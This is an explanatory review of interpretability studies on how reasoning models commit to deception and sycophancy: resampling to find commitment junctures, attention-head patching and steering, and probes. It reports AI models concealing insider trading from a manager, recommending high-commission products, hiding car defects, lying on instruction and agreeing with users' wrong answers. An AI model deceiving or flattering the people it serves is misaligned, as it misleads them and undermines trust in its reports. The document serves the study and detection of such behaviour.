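Resampling can show where a reasoning model settles on the answer to a maths problem, or on deceiving someone. In May 2026, Merrill and Srivastava applied the method to 100,000 reasoning traces in which a model had a reason to mislead another party. They then searched for attention heads behind the decisive sentences. They cite Lasy and colleagues' memorisation circuits and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' work on long responses as forerunners of this search.

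### Commitment, deceptive answers and intent

Most deception datasets label a finished answer as honest or deceptive. But a reasoning model samples its words, so the same prompt can lead to an honest answer on one run and a deceptive one on the next. Merrill and Srivastava instead ask how likely a deceptive ending is, given the reasoning so far. They keep the first $k$ sentences of a trace, let the model write the rest $M$ times, and compute the deception rate:

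$$\hat p(k)=\frac{\text{number of deceptive completions}}{M}$$

A commitment juncture is a sentence at which the rate of deceptive completions jumps. Commitment therefore describes the distribution of possible endings, and the original run can end differently from most of them. If only 5 of 50 completions from a sentence are deceptive, the model has not committed to deceiving at that point, even if the original run ended in deception.

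Commitment is also different from an intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to believe. People can also try to deceive with true statements. In one example, Mary had a date with her ex-boyfriend last night, but when John asks whether she has seen him this week, she truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks. Lying and misleading with the truth both depend on what the speaker believes and intends, which a deception rate doesn't measure.

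In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish an action taken because of its effect on someone's beliefs from a conditioned response, such as an opossum playing dead. They suggest telling the two apart by changing what the other party appears to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a test of this kind with a simulated trading system that had used inside information. The system's preference for hiding this from its manager was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B, and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B, when the manager did not already know. Most of the effect came from positively worded questions. With negatively worded ones, it shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen. So the other party's knowledge can influence what a model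 conceals, but the effect depends heavily on wording. Merrill and Srivastava did not vary the other party's knowledge, and they acknowledge that their labels record actions, not intent.

### Five situations that reward deception

Merrill and Srivastava built five environments in which the model's character knows something that the other party does not. The rules of each environment determine which actions count as deceptive, so a program could label all 94 million completions without a human or model judge.

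| Environment | What the model's character knows | Action that counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own hand | Playing a face-down card that does not match the claimed rank |
| Maze Guide | The full map and the shortest directions | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Each product's return, volatility and commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest volatility |
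| Car Sales | The car's defects | Choosing to conceal a defect when the buyer asks about it |
| Offer Negotiation | Its own alternatives to the job offer | Rejecting the offer while claiming to have a higher one |

No prompt in these environments orders the model to deceive, but some come close, even though the paper says that deception "is never prompted". The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer. The car seller has to choose between two actions, one of which is named "conceal issue". One of the job candidate's three options is to claim a higher offer.

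Naming the deceptive option in the prompt could greatly increase a model's preference for it. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the prompt gave the trading system a reason to hide its source, and one version also described how. The description raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

Models also differ in how readily they deceive without instructions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared lying under incentives alone with lying under instruction. In the low-trust condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lying rate rose from 9% to 88% when the prompt told it to deceive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 53% to 86%. In the game described in *Four Bridges* (2026), frontier models deceived without instructions at an average rate of 73%. Merrill and Srivastava's prompts, however, fall between a bare incentive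 and an instruction to deceive.

The labels are exact, but they do not always match what people mean by deception. Merrill and Srivastava point out that in the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is a mistake. Mistakes may be less common than this suggests, because the prompt gives the guide the shortest directions. A more serious concern is that a guide who prolongs the route is doing what the prompt asked.

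The car seller's label depends only on the action it selects, so a seller that selects "disclose" and then plays down an oil leak in its message is still labelled honest. In Bluff, both players know that false claims are part of the game.

### Finding the jump

Merrill and Srivastava ran each model repeatedly from the same situation and, when it produced both honest and deceptive traces, kept one of each. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1: R1-Distill Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B. For each model and environment, they collected about 2,500 traces of each kind.

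This pairing rules out differences between prompts as an explanation for differences between honest and deceptive traces. It also restricts the data to situations where the model is sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, and it doesn't record how often the model deceives. A situation that leads to deception in one of twenty runs contributes one honest and one deceptive trace, the same as a situation that leads to deception in half of them.

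The traces average 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model, and each estimate of the deception rate takes 50 completions. To avoid testing every sentence, Merrill and Srivastava search in two stages:

1. Use binary search to look for the earliest sentence after which more than half of the completions are deceptive.
2. Among the sentences tested so far, find the neighbouring two with the largest rise between them, and test a sentence midway between them. Repeat this eight times.

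In a trace of 64 sentences, the binary search takes about six tests, bringing the total to 14. This matches the average of 14 to 15 sentences tested per trace.

Suppose the search narrows down to sentences 41 and 42 of a car seller's reasoning. From sentence 41, 10 of 50 completions conceal the defect, a rate of 0.20. From sentence 42, 31 of 50 do, a rate of 0.62. The jump is

$$\Delta_{42}=0.62-0.20=0.42$$

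Merrill and Srivastava count a rise of more than 0.3 as a deceptive juncture and a fall of more than 0.3 as an honest one, so sentence 42 is a deceptive juncture.

They chose 0.3 to exclude changes due to sampling noise. The standard error of a rate $p$ estimated from 50 completions is largest at $p=0.5$, where it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx0.071$$

The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.071^2+0.071^2}$, or about 0.10, so a change of 0.3 is about three standard errors. With the rates in the example, the standard error is 0.089 and the jump is 4.7 standard errors.

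A jump this large is unlikely to be pure noise, but the search favours jumps that noise has exaggerated. If the true jump is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.10, the measured jump will exceed 0.3 about 16% of the time. Small changes were also much more common than large ones, and about two-thirds of the measured changes above 0.1 were no larger than 0.2. Some reported junctures are therefore probably smaller shifts exaggerated by noise, and sampling new completions at each juncture would help identify them.

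Merrill and Srivastava tested whether 50 completions were enough by generating 100 for every sentence in 100 short Bluff traces. Estimates from 50 completions differed from those using all 100 by 0.033 on average, and they placed 94% of the large jumps within one sentence of the original location. This check somewhat overstates the agreement because the 50 completions were among the 100.

### How often junctures occur

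Many traces have no juncture. The table shows the share of traces with at least one, and how far through the trace the first one comes on average.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
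| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Much of the variation may come from how likely the model was to deceive before it started reasoning. Ignoring sampling error, the deception rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model might write next:

$$p(k-1)=\sum_s P(s\mid y_{1:k-1})\;p(y_{1:k-1},s)$$

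Here $y_{1:k-1}$ is the trace so far, $s$ is a possible next sentence, and $p(y_{1:k-1},s)$ is the deception rate once the model has written $s$. In the car example, sentence 42 raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.62, so the alternatives to that sentence must have averaged less than 0.20. A juncture is therefore a point where the deception rate depends on which sentence the model happens to sample.

In a deceptive trace, the deception rate has to rise from its starting value to nearly 1, in one jump or in many small steps. If the model deceives in 80% of runs from some situation, the rate in its deceptive traces has only 0.2 left to rise, so few will contain a jump above 0.3. In its honest traces the rate has to fall by 0.8, so many will contain a large drop. This would explain the figures for GPT-OSS-20B and the reverse pattern for Qwen-7B in the maze, where 81.8% of deceptive traces have a deceptive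 juncture and only 1.6% of honest traces have an honest one. If so, the frequency of junctures depends more on which way a model leaned at the start than on how suddenly it decides. The paper's tables don't include the starting rates needed to test this explanation.

Some deceptive traces may also move toward deception gradually. *Thought Branches* describes a similar pattern outside deception, where a model answers a multiple-choice question after seeing a hint that it never mentions. The hint's influence on the answer usually built up over many sentences instead of jumping at a single sentence.

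### Whether the decision forms at the juncture

On average, the first juncture comes a little over halfway through the trace. The model could have chosen earlier and only written its choice down at that point. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test.

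The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes applied before the reasoning predicted its answers less well than they predicted those of ordinary instruction-tuned models on all but one dataset. Steering had a negligible effect.

A model that reaches a late juncture may have leaned towards deceiving earlier, but its earlier reasoning had not fixed the outcome. The rate of deceptive completions can't exceed 1, so it must have been below 0.7 just before a jump of more than 0.3. More than three in ten completions from that point therefore still ended honestly.

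Human readers usually recognise the decision at the juncture too. Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers extracts from traces that ended deceptively and asked what the model would do next. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of extracts that stopped just before the juncture and 78.7% of those that included it. In another test, workers read the reasoning and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision was clear. Where a majority chose a sentence, it was the detected one 96.8% of the time. That figure leaves out the unclear cases, and workers answered "no clear decision yet" 34.2% of the time. Individual workers who chose a sentence matched the detected one 63% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 77% to 88% of the time for the other models.

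These results suggest that many junctures are sentences in which the model states a choice. In an investment example, the model alternates between considering the client's interests and the commission, then concludes that the advisor should recommend Option 2. After that, the model may deceive mainly because it keeps its text consistent with what it has already written.

Shkolnikov observed this kind of consistency in a guessing game. When a prompt told models to choose a number secretly, their later answers were spread over all ten options. But once a number had been sampled and the experimenter had put it in the text, the models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time. Similarly, the model at a juncture may simply have sampled one of several plausible plans and then stuck to it.

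Sudden commitment isn't specific to deception either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) studied how three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, reach answers to maths, logic and science questions, by cutting each trace after every sentence and forcing the model to answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and it came 43% to 68% of the way through, depending on the dataset.

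Their method favours large rises, because they excluded traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. Even so, reasoning models seem to settle abruptly on many kinds of answer. Abruptness is therefore not a sign of deception, and a juncture is deceptive only if it leads to a deceptive ending.

### Predicting junctures from inside the model

If deceptive commitment had a distinct signature, a classifier trained in some environments should recognise it in another. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments and tested them on the fifth. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random deceptive juncture above a random sentence boundary that isn't one, so 0.5 is chance.

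Classifiers that used only the words of the trace scored 0.47 to 0.54, which is unsurprising because the words that signal commitment differ between a card game and a car sale. Classifiers that used final-layer activations scored 0.65 to 0.71, and those that used measures of attention scored 0.64 to 0.73. Combining the attention measures with compressed activations gave 0.70 to 0.76. The most useful attention measures track how much the model attends to the current sentence rather than earlier text, and how this changes from one sentence to the next.

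Merrill and Srivastava conclude that commitment involves changes in attention that carry over between environments. But some of the signal could come from position in the trace. The most important features compare the current attention value with the smallest or largest value so far, and these gaps tend to widen as a trace gets longer. Junctures tend to come late, so a classifier could score above chance by detecting only that a trace is already long. None of the baselines uses position alone.

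### The search for heads

For the circuit search, Merrill and Srivastava paired the text before a deceptive juncture with two continuations, the deceptive sentence $s_D$ that the model originally wrote and an honest continuation $s_H$ sampled from the same point. This contrast pair lets them patch the sentence where the deception rate jumps.

They teacher-force the deceptive sentence, which has $n$ tokens, and compute its average log-probability after the shared text $p$:

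$$\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(s_{D,j}\mid p,\,s_{D,1},\dots,s_{D,j-1})$$

Attribution patching then ranks the heads by how much less likely the sentence should become if the head's activations came from the honest continuation:

$$A_h\approx-\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z^{H}_{h,j}-z^{D}_{h,j})^\top\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^{D}_{h,j}}$$

Here $z^D_{h,j}$ and $z^H_{h,j}$ are head $h$'s outputs at the $j$-th token of the deceptive and honest continuations. The formula uses the gradient at a single point, so it has the same weakness as plain EAP.

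The researchers next patch the top-ranked heads over the whole sentence, because no single token is known to contain the decision. They replace the activation at each token of the deceptive sentence with the activation at the same position in the honest sentence. If the honest sentence is too short, they extend it with the sentences that follow. They try the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads, and keep the smallest set that at least halves the deceptive sentence's probability on validation examples from Bluff.

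The probability here is the geometric mean per token, and the reduction is

$$1-e^{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell}$$

For a 20-token sentence, a 50% reduction is like making every token half as likely, which lowers the probability of the whole sentence by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. The threshold is therefore much stricter than halving the sentence's probability, which would take a reduction of only 3.4% per token.

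The selected sets contain 8 heads in Llama-8B (0.8% of its heads), 64 in Qwen-14B (3.3%), 32 in Qwen-7B (4.1%) and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). Merrill and Srivastava then tested these sets, unchanged, on new Bluff examples and on the other environments.

### Results and controls

The experiment has four controls, each with the same number of heads as the selected set. The first two patch honest activations into other heads chosen at random, in one case with the same number in each layer. The third replaces the selected heads' activations with an average over deceptive sentences from ten unrelated traces. The fourth adds the average difference between deceptive and honest activations to the selected heads, which pushes them towards deception.

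Each cell in the table gives the percentage reduction in the deceptive sentence's per-token probability, first in Bluff and then averaged over the other environments.

| Model | Selected heads, honest activations | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations | Selected heads, push towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6 / 52.8 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 6.3 / 10.8 |
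| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2 / 48.2 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5 / 30.7 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 / 77.3 | 27.9 / 28.8 | 25.2 / 31.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

The selected heads had a much larger effect than random ones in every model, and most of that effect carried over from a card game to advice, sales or negotiation. The average for the other environments covers all four environments for three of the models, but only three environments for Qwen-7B.

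The evidence that these heads carry something specific to honesty or deception is strongest for the two Qwen models. Outside Bluff, honest activations reduced the probability in these models more than twice as much as unrelated deceptive activations did. The gap was smaller for Llama-8B, where the reductions were 30.7% and 21.0%.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the two figures were 77.3% and 69.1%, with standard errors of 5.0 and 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Pushing the heads towards deception halved the per-token probability of a deceptive sentence outside Bluff in this model, although it should not have made the sentence less likely. The model's 128 heads seem to matter for producing the sentence whatever the replacement activations represent.

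Even for the Qwen models, the comparison is biased towards honest activations. Merrill and Srivastava chose the heads because swapping in honest activations there had a large estimated effect, and didn't optimise the choice for any other replacement. Averaging over ten deceptive sentences also removes most of what is particular to each one, so swapping in the average may be less disruptive.

The score measures the probability of one exact wording. A Bluff player with no fives might reason, "I'll play the seven and call it a five." The honest alternative might be "I'll play no cards this turn." Activations from the honest sentence carry information about different words, so they would make the deceptive sentence less likely even if the heads had no role in deception. Activations from another deceptive sentence, such as "A nine could pass for a five", might also make it less likely.

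A fairer control would patch in a second deceptive sentence sampled after the same text. If this suppressed the original sentence as much as patching in the honest one does, the heads would be carrying the sentence's content rather than its honesty. Lasy and colleagues' Decision circuit has a similar problem. GCM's score is less vulnerable to this kind of general disruption because it compares two replies.

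The search leaves out MLP layers and doesn't trace any connections, so it doesn't show what information the heads receive or which later components use their output. Merrill and Srivastava also patched in only one direction. Putting deceptive activations into the honest sentence would test whether these heads are sufficient to make a deceptive sentence more likely.

### Steering the model away from deception

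Making one deceptive sentence unlikely doesn't necessarily make the model honest, since it can write a different deceptive sentence or return to the same plan later. To measure behaviour directly, Merrill and Srivastava steered Qwen-7B while it generated text freely. For each selected head $h$, they computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activations over the commitment sentences,

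$$d_h=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar z_h^{H}-\bar z_h^{D}\right]$$

and added $2d_h$ to the head's output for the first 50 tokens. They started from ten points just before a juncture in each environment, choosing ones with a high deception rate. The average rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, and it fell in all five environments even though the heads and the direction came from Bluff.

This is the paper's best evidence that the heads can influence what the model does, but more than four-fifths of the original deception rate remained. Merrill and Srivastava call the reduction a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model can return to deception after the first 50 tokens. Stronger or longer steering might work better, but it might also make the reasoning incoherent, and they tested only this setting in one model.

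The steering test also doesn't show that these particular heads are the right place to intervene, because it doesn't compare them with other heads. Its controls are unsteered generation and a shuffled direction. That comparison matters because steering random heads was enough in the haiku task.

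## Attention heads shared by lying and sycophancy

A language model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still agree with a user who says it is Sydney. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that the model notices the error in such cases, because largely the same attention heads respond to a user's false belief as to any false statement. Pandey calls this a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying. The overlap raises the question of what each study of lying has measured.

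### Falsehoods, lies and deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that some other definitions also require an intention to deceive. An instructed lie is a false answer that the prompt asks for. In sycophantic agreement, a model that would otherwise answer correctly adopts the user's wrong answer.

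Smith and colleagues define strategic deception more narrowly, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. They exclude statements the speaker knows are false but makes without that aim. They also set sycophancy aside, because developers can measure it from behaviour alone.

Besides Pandey, three studies have looked for the components behind such behaviour in short answers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) and *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studied instructed lies. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) studied a model keeping a secret. None tested strategic deception.

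| Study and its own term | The model's task | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, "lying" | Answer true/false questions after an instruction to lie | Instructed lies |
| Huan and colleagues, "lying" | Answer factual questions after an instruction to lie | Instructed lies |
| Pandey, "sycophancy" | Tell a user whether their answer is right | Response to wrong and right answers, and agreement with wrong ones |
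| Pandey, "factual lying" | Judge whether a statement is true | Response to false and true statements, even if the model judges them honestly |
| Pandey, "instructed lying" | Assert a wrong answer on request | Instructed lies |
| Lim and colleagues, "deception" | Respond to a request for a secret word | Withholding the word |

### Heads behind instructed lies

Campbell and colleagues told Llama-2-70B-chat to lie about easy true/false statements. They took accuracy far below 50% as a sign of lying, because a model must be able to identify the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

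Campbell and colleagues raised accuracy from 2% to 63% by copying the activations of attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into the lying run. Leaving each one out of this patch in turn, they found 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total, that made the patch less effective when omitted. Patching only these heads raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 83%. On five other topics, the patched model's accuracy ranged from 40% for inventions to 72% for companies.

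The patched activations may have carried the honest run's answer. Huan and colleagues avoided this problem by setting heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads, chosen greedily, reduced false answers to about the model's ordinary error rate. This method adds nothing from an honest run, so the model must have produced the true answers itself.

However, the 12 heads may only read the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that the chat template's tokens between the question and the reply attend to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and that blocking this attention disrupted the lying. Without the word "lie", the model has only an ordinary question to answer. The same doubt applies to the early head whose removal stopped recitation in Pythia-1B. Zeroing 20 heads also restored the truth in a longer answer about Jeff Bezos, but that is a single example.

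Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish true from false statements. In many heads, probes trained on honest runs worked on lying runs up to about layer 23 but gave the opposite answer in later layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B when they told it to lie or to agree with the user. But the reversal also occurred when the model had to say whether an object was on another person's left or right, which involves no falsehood. It therefore seems to reflect the model converting one answer into another, whatever the reason. One of Campbell and colleagues' lying prompts involves little more than such a conversion, since the model is told to swap the labels "True" and "False".

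Results from instructed lies may not carry over to other lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to deny beliefs visible in their written reasoning. Detectors using activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained ones (chance is 0.5).

### Two rankings with the same heads

Pandey studied twelve open models from five labs, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the true/false task, the model judges whether a statement answering a different trivia question is true. Each task contrasts wrong answers with right ones.

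Pandey scored every head by how much its output at the last token of the prompt differs between the two:

$$w_h=\lVert W_O^h(\bar v_h^{+}-\bar v_h^{-})\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the averages of what head $h$ collects from earlier tokens on the two kinds of prompt, and $W_O^h$ is the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream. A high score means that the head's output depends strongly on whether the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the head affects the reply.

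The overlap test takes the top $K$ heads from each ranking, where $K$ is the square root of the number of heads $N$, rounded up. Two random sets of this size share $K^2/N$ heads on average, or about one. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so $K$ is 15 and the expected overlap is 1.08 heads. Its two rankings shared 13 of their top 15. Across the twelve models, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

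When Pandey replaced the true/false task with another that still required judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 13 heads. It fell to 5 when the replacement task did not require that judgement. This is good evidence that the shared heads respond to whether an answer is correct. But one would also expect this result from two tasks that both contrast wrong answers with right ones, and neither ranking takes the model's reply into account. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) similarly object that the shared heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion".

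Instructed lying overlapped less with sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, the two shared 6 of their top 15 heads, which is 5.5 times the number expected by chance. For unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, the overlap was four to seven times chance. The lying and honest prompts also differ in more than honesty, because only the lying prompt names a wrong answer.

Ranking heads by their effect on the output can give different results from ranking them by size. When Pandey patched heads one at a time, the sycophancy and true/false tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but most of Llama-3.1-8B's top heads are still specific to one task.

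### Edges between the heads

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently, so Pandey also used path patching, which changes what one head sends to one later component without changing what it sends to the others. In this study, each connection, or edge, runs from a head to a later head or directly to the output.

In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on true/false judgements. When instructed lying was included, the correlations across 216 edges ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave similar results. These figures suggest that the tasks share connections as well as heads, though a few edges with very large effects could produce such high correlations. The effects of patching whole heads in Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of only 0.78.

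### Silencing the shared heads

Setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on true/false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge.

In this model, the shared heads help it resist a user's error. The result also complicates the claim that the model detects a user's error with the same circuitry it uses for any false statement, because silencing these heads did not lower its accuracy at judging statements. The heads respond to falsehood in both tasks, but the model seems to depend on them only when a user is involved.

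Silencing the shared heads might also have made the model more likely to agree with anything. Pandey doesn't report how often it agreed with correct opinions, which would help to show this. In another test, Pandey disabled all the attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and restored only the top two shared ones. The model then agreed with 58% of wrong opinions, compared with 32% when intact. Agreement rose both when the shared heads were missing and when two of them were the only heads left. A general tendency to agree when damaged would explain both results.

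Qwen3-8B behaved in the opposite way. It initially agreed with every wrong opinion, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Pandey counts its factual accuracy as preserved because it stayed at 50%, but a model could get 50% by guessing.

### What post-training changed

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same pretrained weights but different post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, while the overlap between the two rankings fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads.

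Pandey also removed the "sycophancy direction", the average difference between activations on wrong and right opinions, from the residual stream. This raised agreement with wrong opinions by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

A controlled experiment gave a similar result. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct mistaken users, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. But probes trained to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones worked about as well on true and false statements as before the training. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences also barely changed the probes' performance.

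Pandey describes this as alignment training masking the circuit without removing it. The heads that persist respond to errors, and in Gemma-2-2B they reduce sycophancy. A model needs to recognise mistakes to correct them, so successful training against sycophancy ought to leave such heads in place. Their persistence doesn't necessarily mean that the model still has a hidden tendency to flatter.

### Heads that a 70B model can do without

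Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B (95% confidence interval −10 to +17) and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Neither result shows that the heads are necessary. Pandey attributes the small effects to redundancy, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the shared heads weren't very important.

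Pandey still calls the heads causally sufficient at this scale. In both models, patching clean activations into them recovered about 13% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. That is much more than random heads recovered, but far below the 85% that Hanna and colleagues set as a target for a circuit. Removing a direction from the residual stream removes every component's contribution along that direction, so it doesn't test particular heads.

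Path patching distinguishes these heads from the others more clearly. In Llama-3.3-70B, their direct effects on the output were more than 1,000 times those of other heads for sycophancy and true/false judgements, but only 6 times for instructed lying. Such ratios can become very large when the other heads' effects are close to zero.

### Whether the model registers the error

Pandey's argument that the model "registers the error and agrees anyway" has four steps:

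1. The same heads respond to false statements and to users' wrong opinions.
2. These heads therefore carry a signal that something is wrong.
3. The signal is present even when the model agrees with the user.
4. Silencing the heads changes how often the model agrees but not what it knows, so agreement is not due to ignorance.

The overlap supports the idea of an error signal, but it doesn't show that the signal is present when the model agrees with a wrong opinion. Pandey's averages include every wrong-opinion prompt, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so the prompts where it did so could have supplied most of the signal.

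One of Pandey's analyses does separate the two kinds of reply. It applies the unembedding at each layer, as Haviv and colleagues did for idioms. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap in log-odds between prompts where the model disagreed and prompts where it agreed peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26, then fell to 8.9. Pandey interprets the peak as a sign that the model computes the right answer before overriding it.

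That pattern seems to suggest the opposite. If the model recognised the error in both cases and overrode that recognition in only one, the gap should be small in the middle layers and widen later. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap did peak at the last layer. A late override could cause this, but so could a decision that builds up gradually.

Chen and colleagues looked only at questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, up to layer 16, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead, but after that the user's answer rose sharply. Patching showed that the opinion had begun to affect the last token around layer 12, through a small set of early heads. Later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, then retrieved the user's answer instead. Ablating a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly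 reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion.

On this account, the opinion redirects the model's search for an answer, so the model may have no earlier judgment to override. However, the unembedding reveals only information already in a form close to the output, so the model could still represent the error in another form.

Sycophancy may also have no single circuit. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just 4 of the top 10 early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) distinguished three modes of sycophancy that produce very similar text but rely on different attention circuitry.

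### Whether a true/false contrast measures lying

To show that a model lies when it agrees with a user, one must show that its reply conflicts with what it believes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing replies in which a model abandoned its earlier answer to match the user's with replies in which it kept its answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements hardly distinguished the two in Llama-3.3-70B, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

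Pandey trained probes on users' opinions and tested them on true and false statements. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey's explanation for the disagreement is that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up details specific to one task, whereas average differences between activations isolate what the tasks share. But according to the paper's appendix, these probes were also logistic regressions trained on the residual stream.

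A simpler explanation is that the two studies label different things. Pandey's labels record whether the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' labels record whether the model has given in. A true/false contrast can detect a user's error without measuring whether the model is lying.

The user's claim may also change what the model treats as true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give such claims too much weight as evidence. They tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models moved towards a user's wrong answer by a similar amount whether the user or only an independent grader would see the reply. They followed the user less often than apparently credible outside sources, but more often than a neutral third party.

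Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in each of two smaller models. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. It had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work, which is closer to the flattery that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered in whole responses.

If a claim persuades the model in this way, the model is mistaken when it agrees, not lying. One could test whether it detects the error by measuring the error signal on wrong opinions that it accepts despite answering correctly on its own. Pandey's account would be much more convincing if the signal were as strong in these cases as when the model rejects an opinion, and if removing the signal made the model agree more often.

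### Features for keeping a secret

Lim and colleagues traced features instead of heads, using attribution graphs for Qwen3-4B. They give the model a secret word, tell it to keep the word hidden, and then have a user ask for it. They count any reply that doesn't reveal the word as deceptive. But a model that openly refuses to share a secret isn't deceiving anyone, so this tests secrecy more than deception.

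They traced the graphs by hand from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and kept 112 features that could change the outcome when steered. Suppressing the ten that appeared most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying those ten made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it. The latter result is hard to explain if the features simply promote concealment.

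The ten features formed a connected cluster. Two of them, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the most connections to the others, so Lim and colleagues steered them together. Suppressing this pair made the model reveal the word in 100% of cases where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for control pairs. Amplifying it made the model withhold the word in 17.3% of cases where it had revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the controls.

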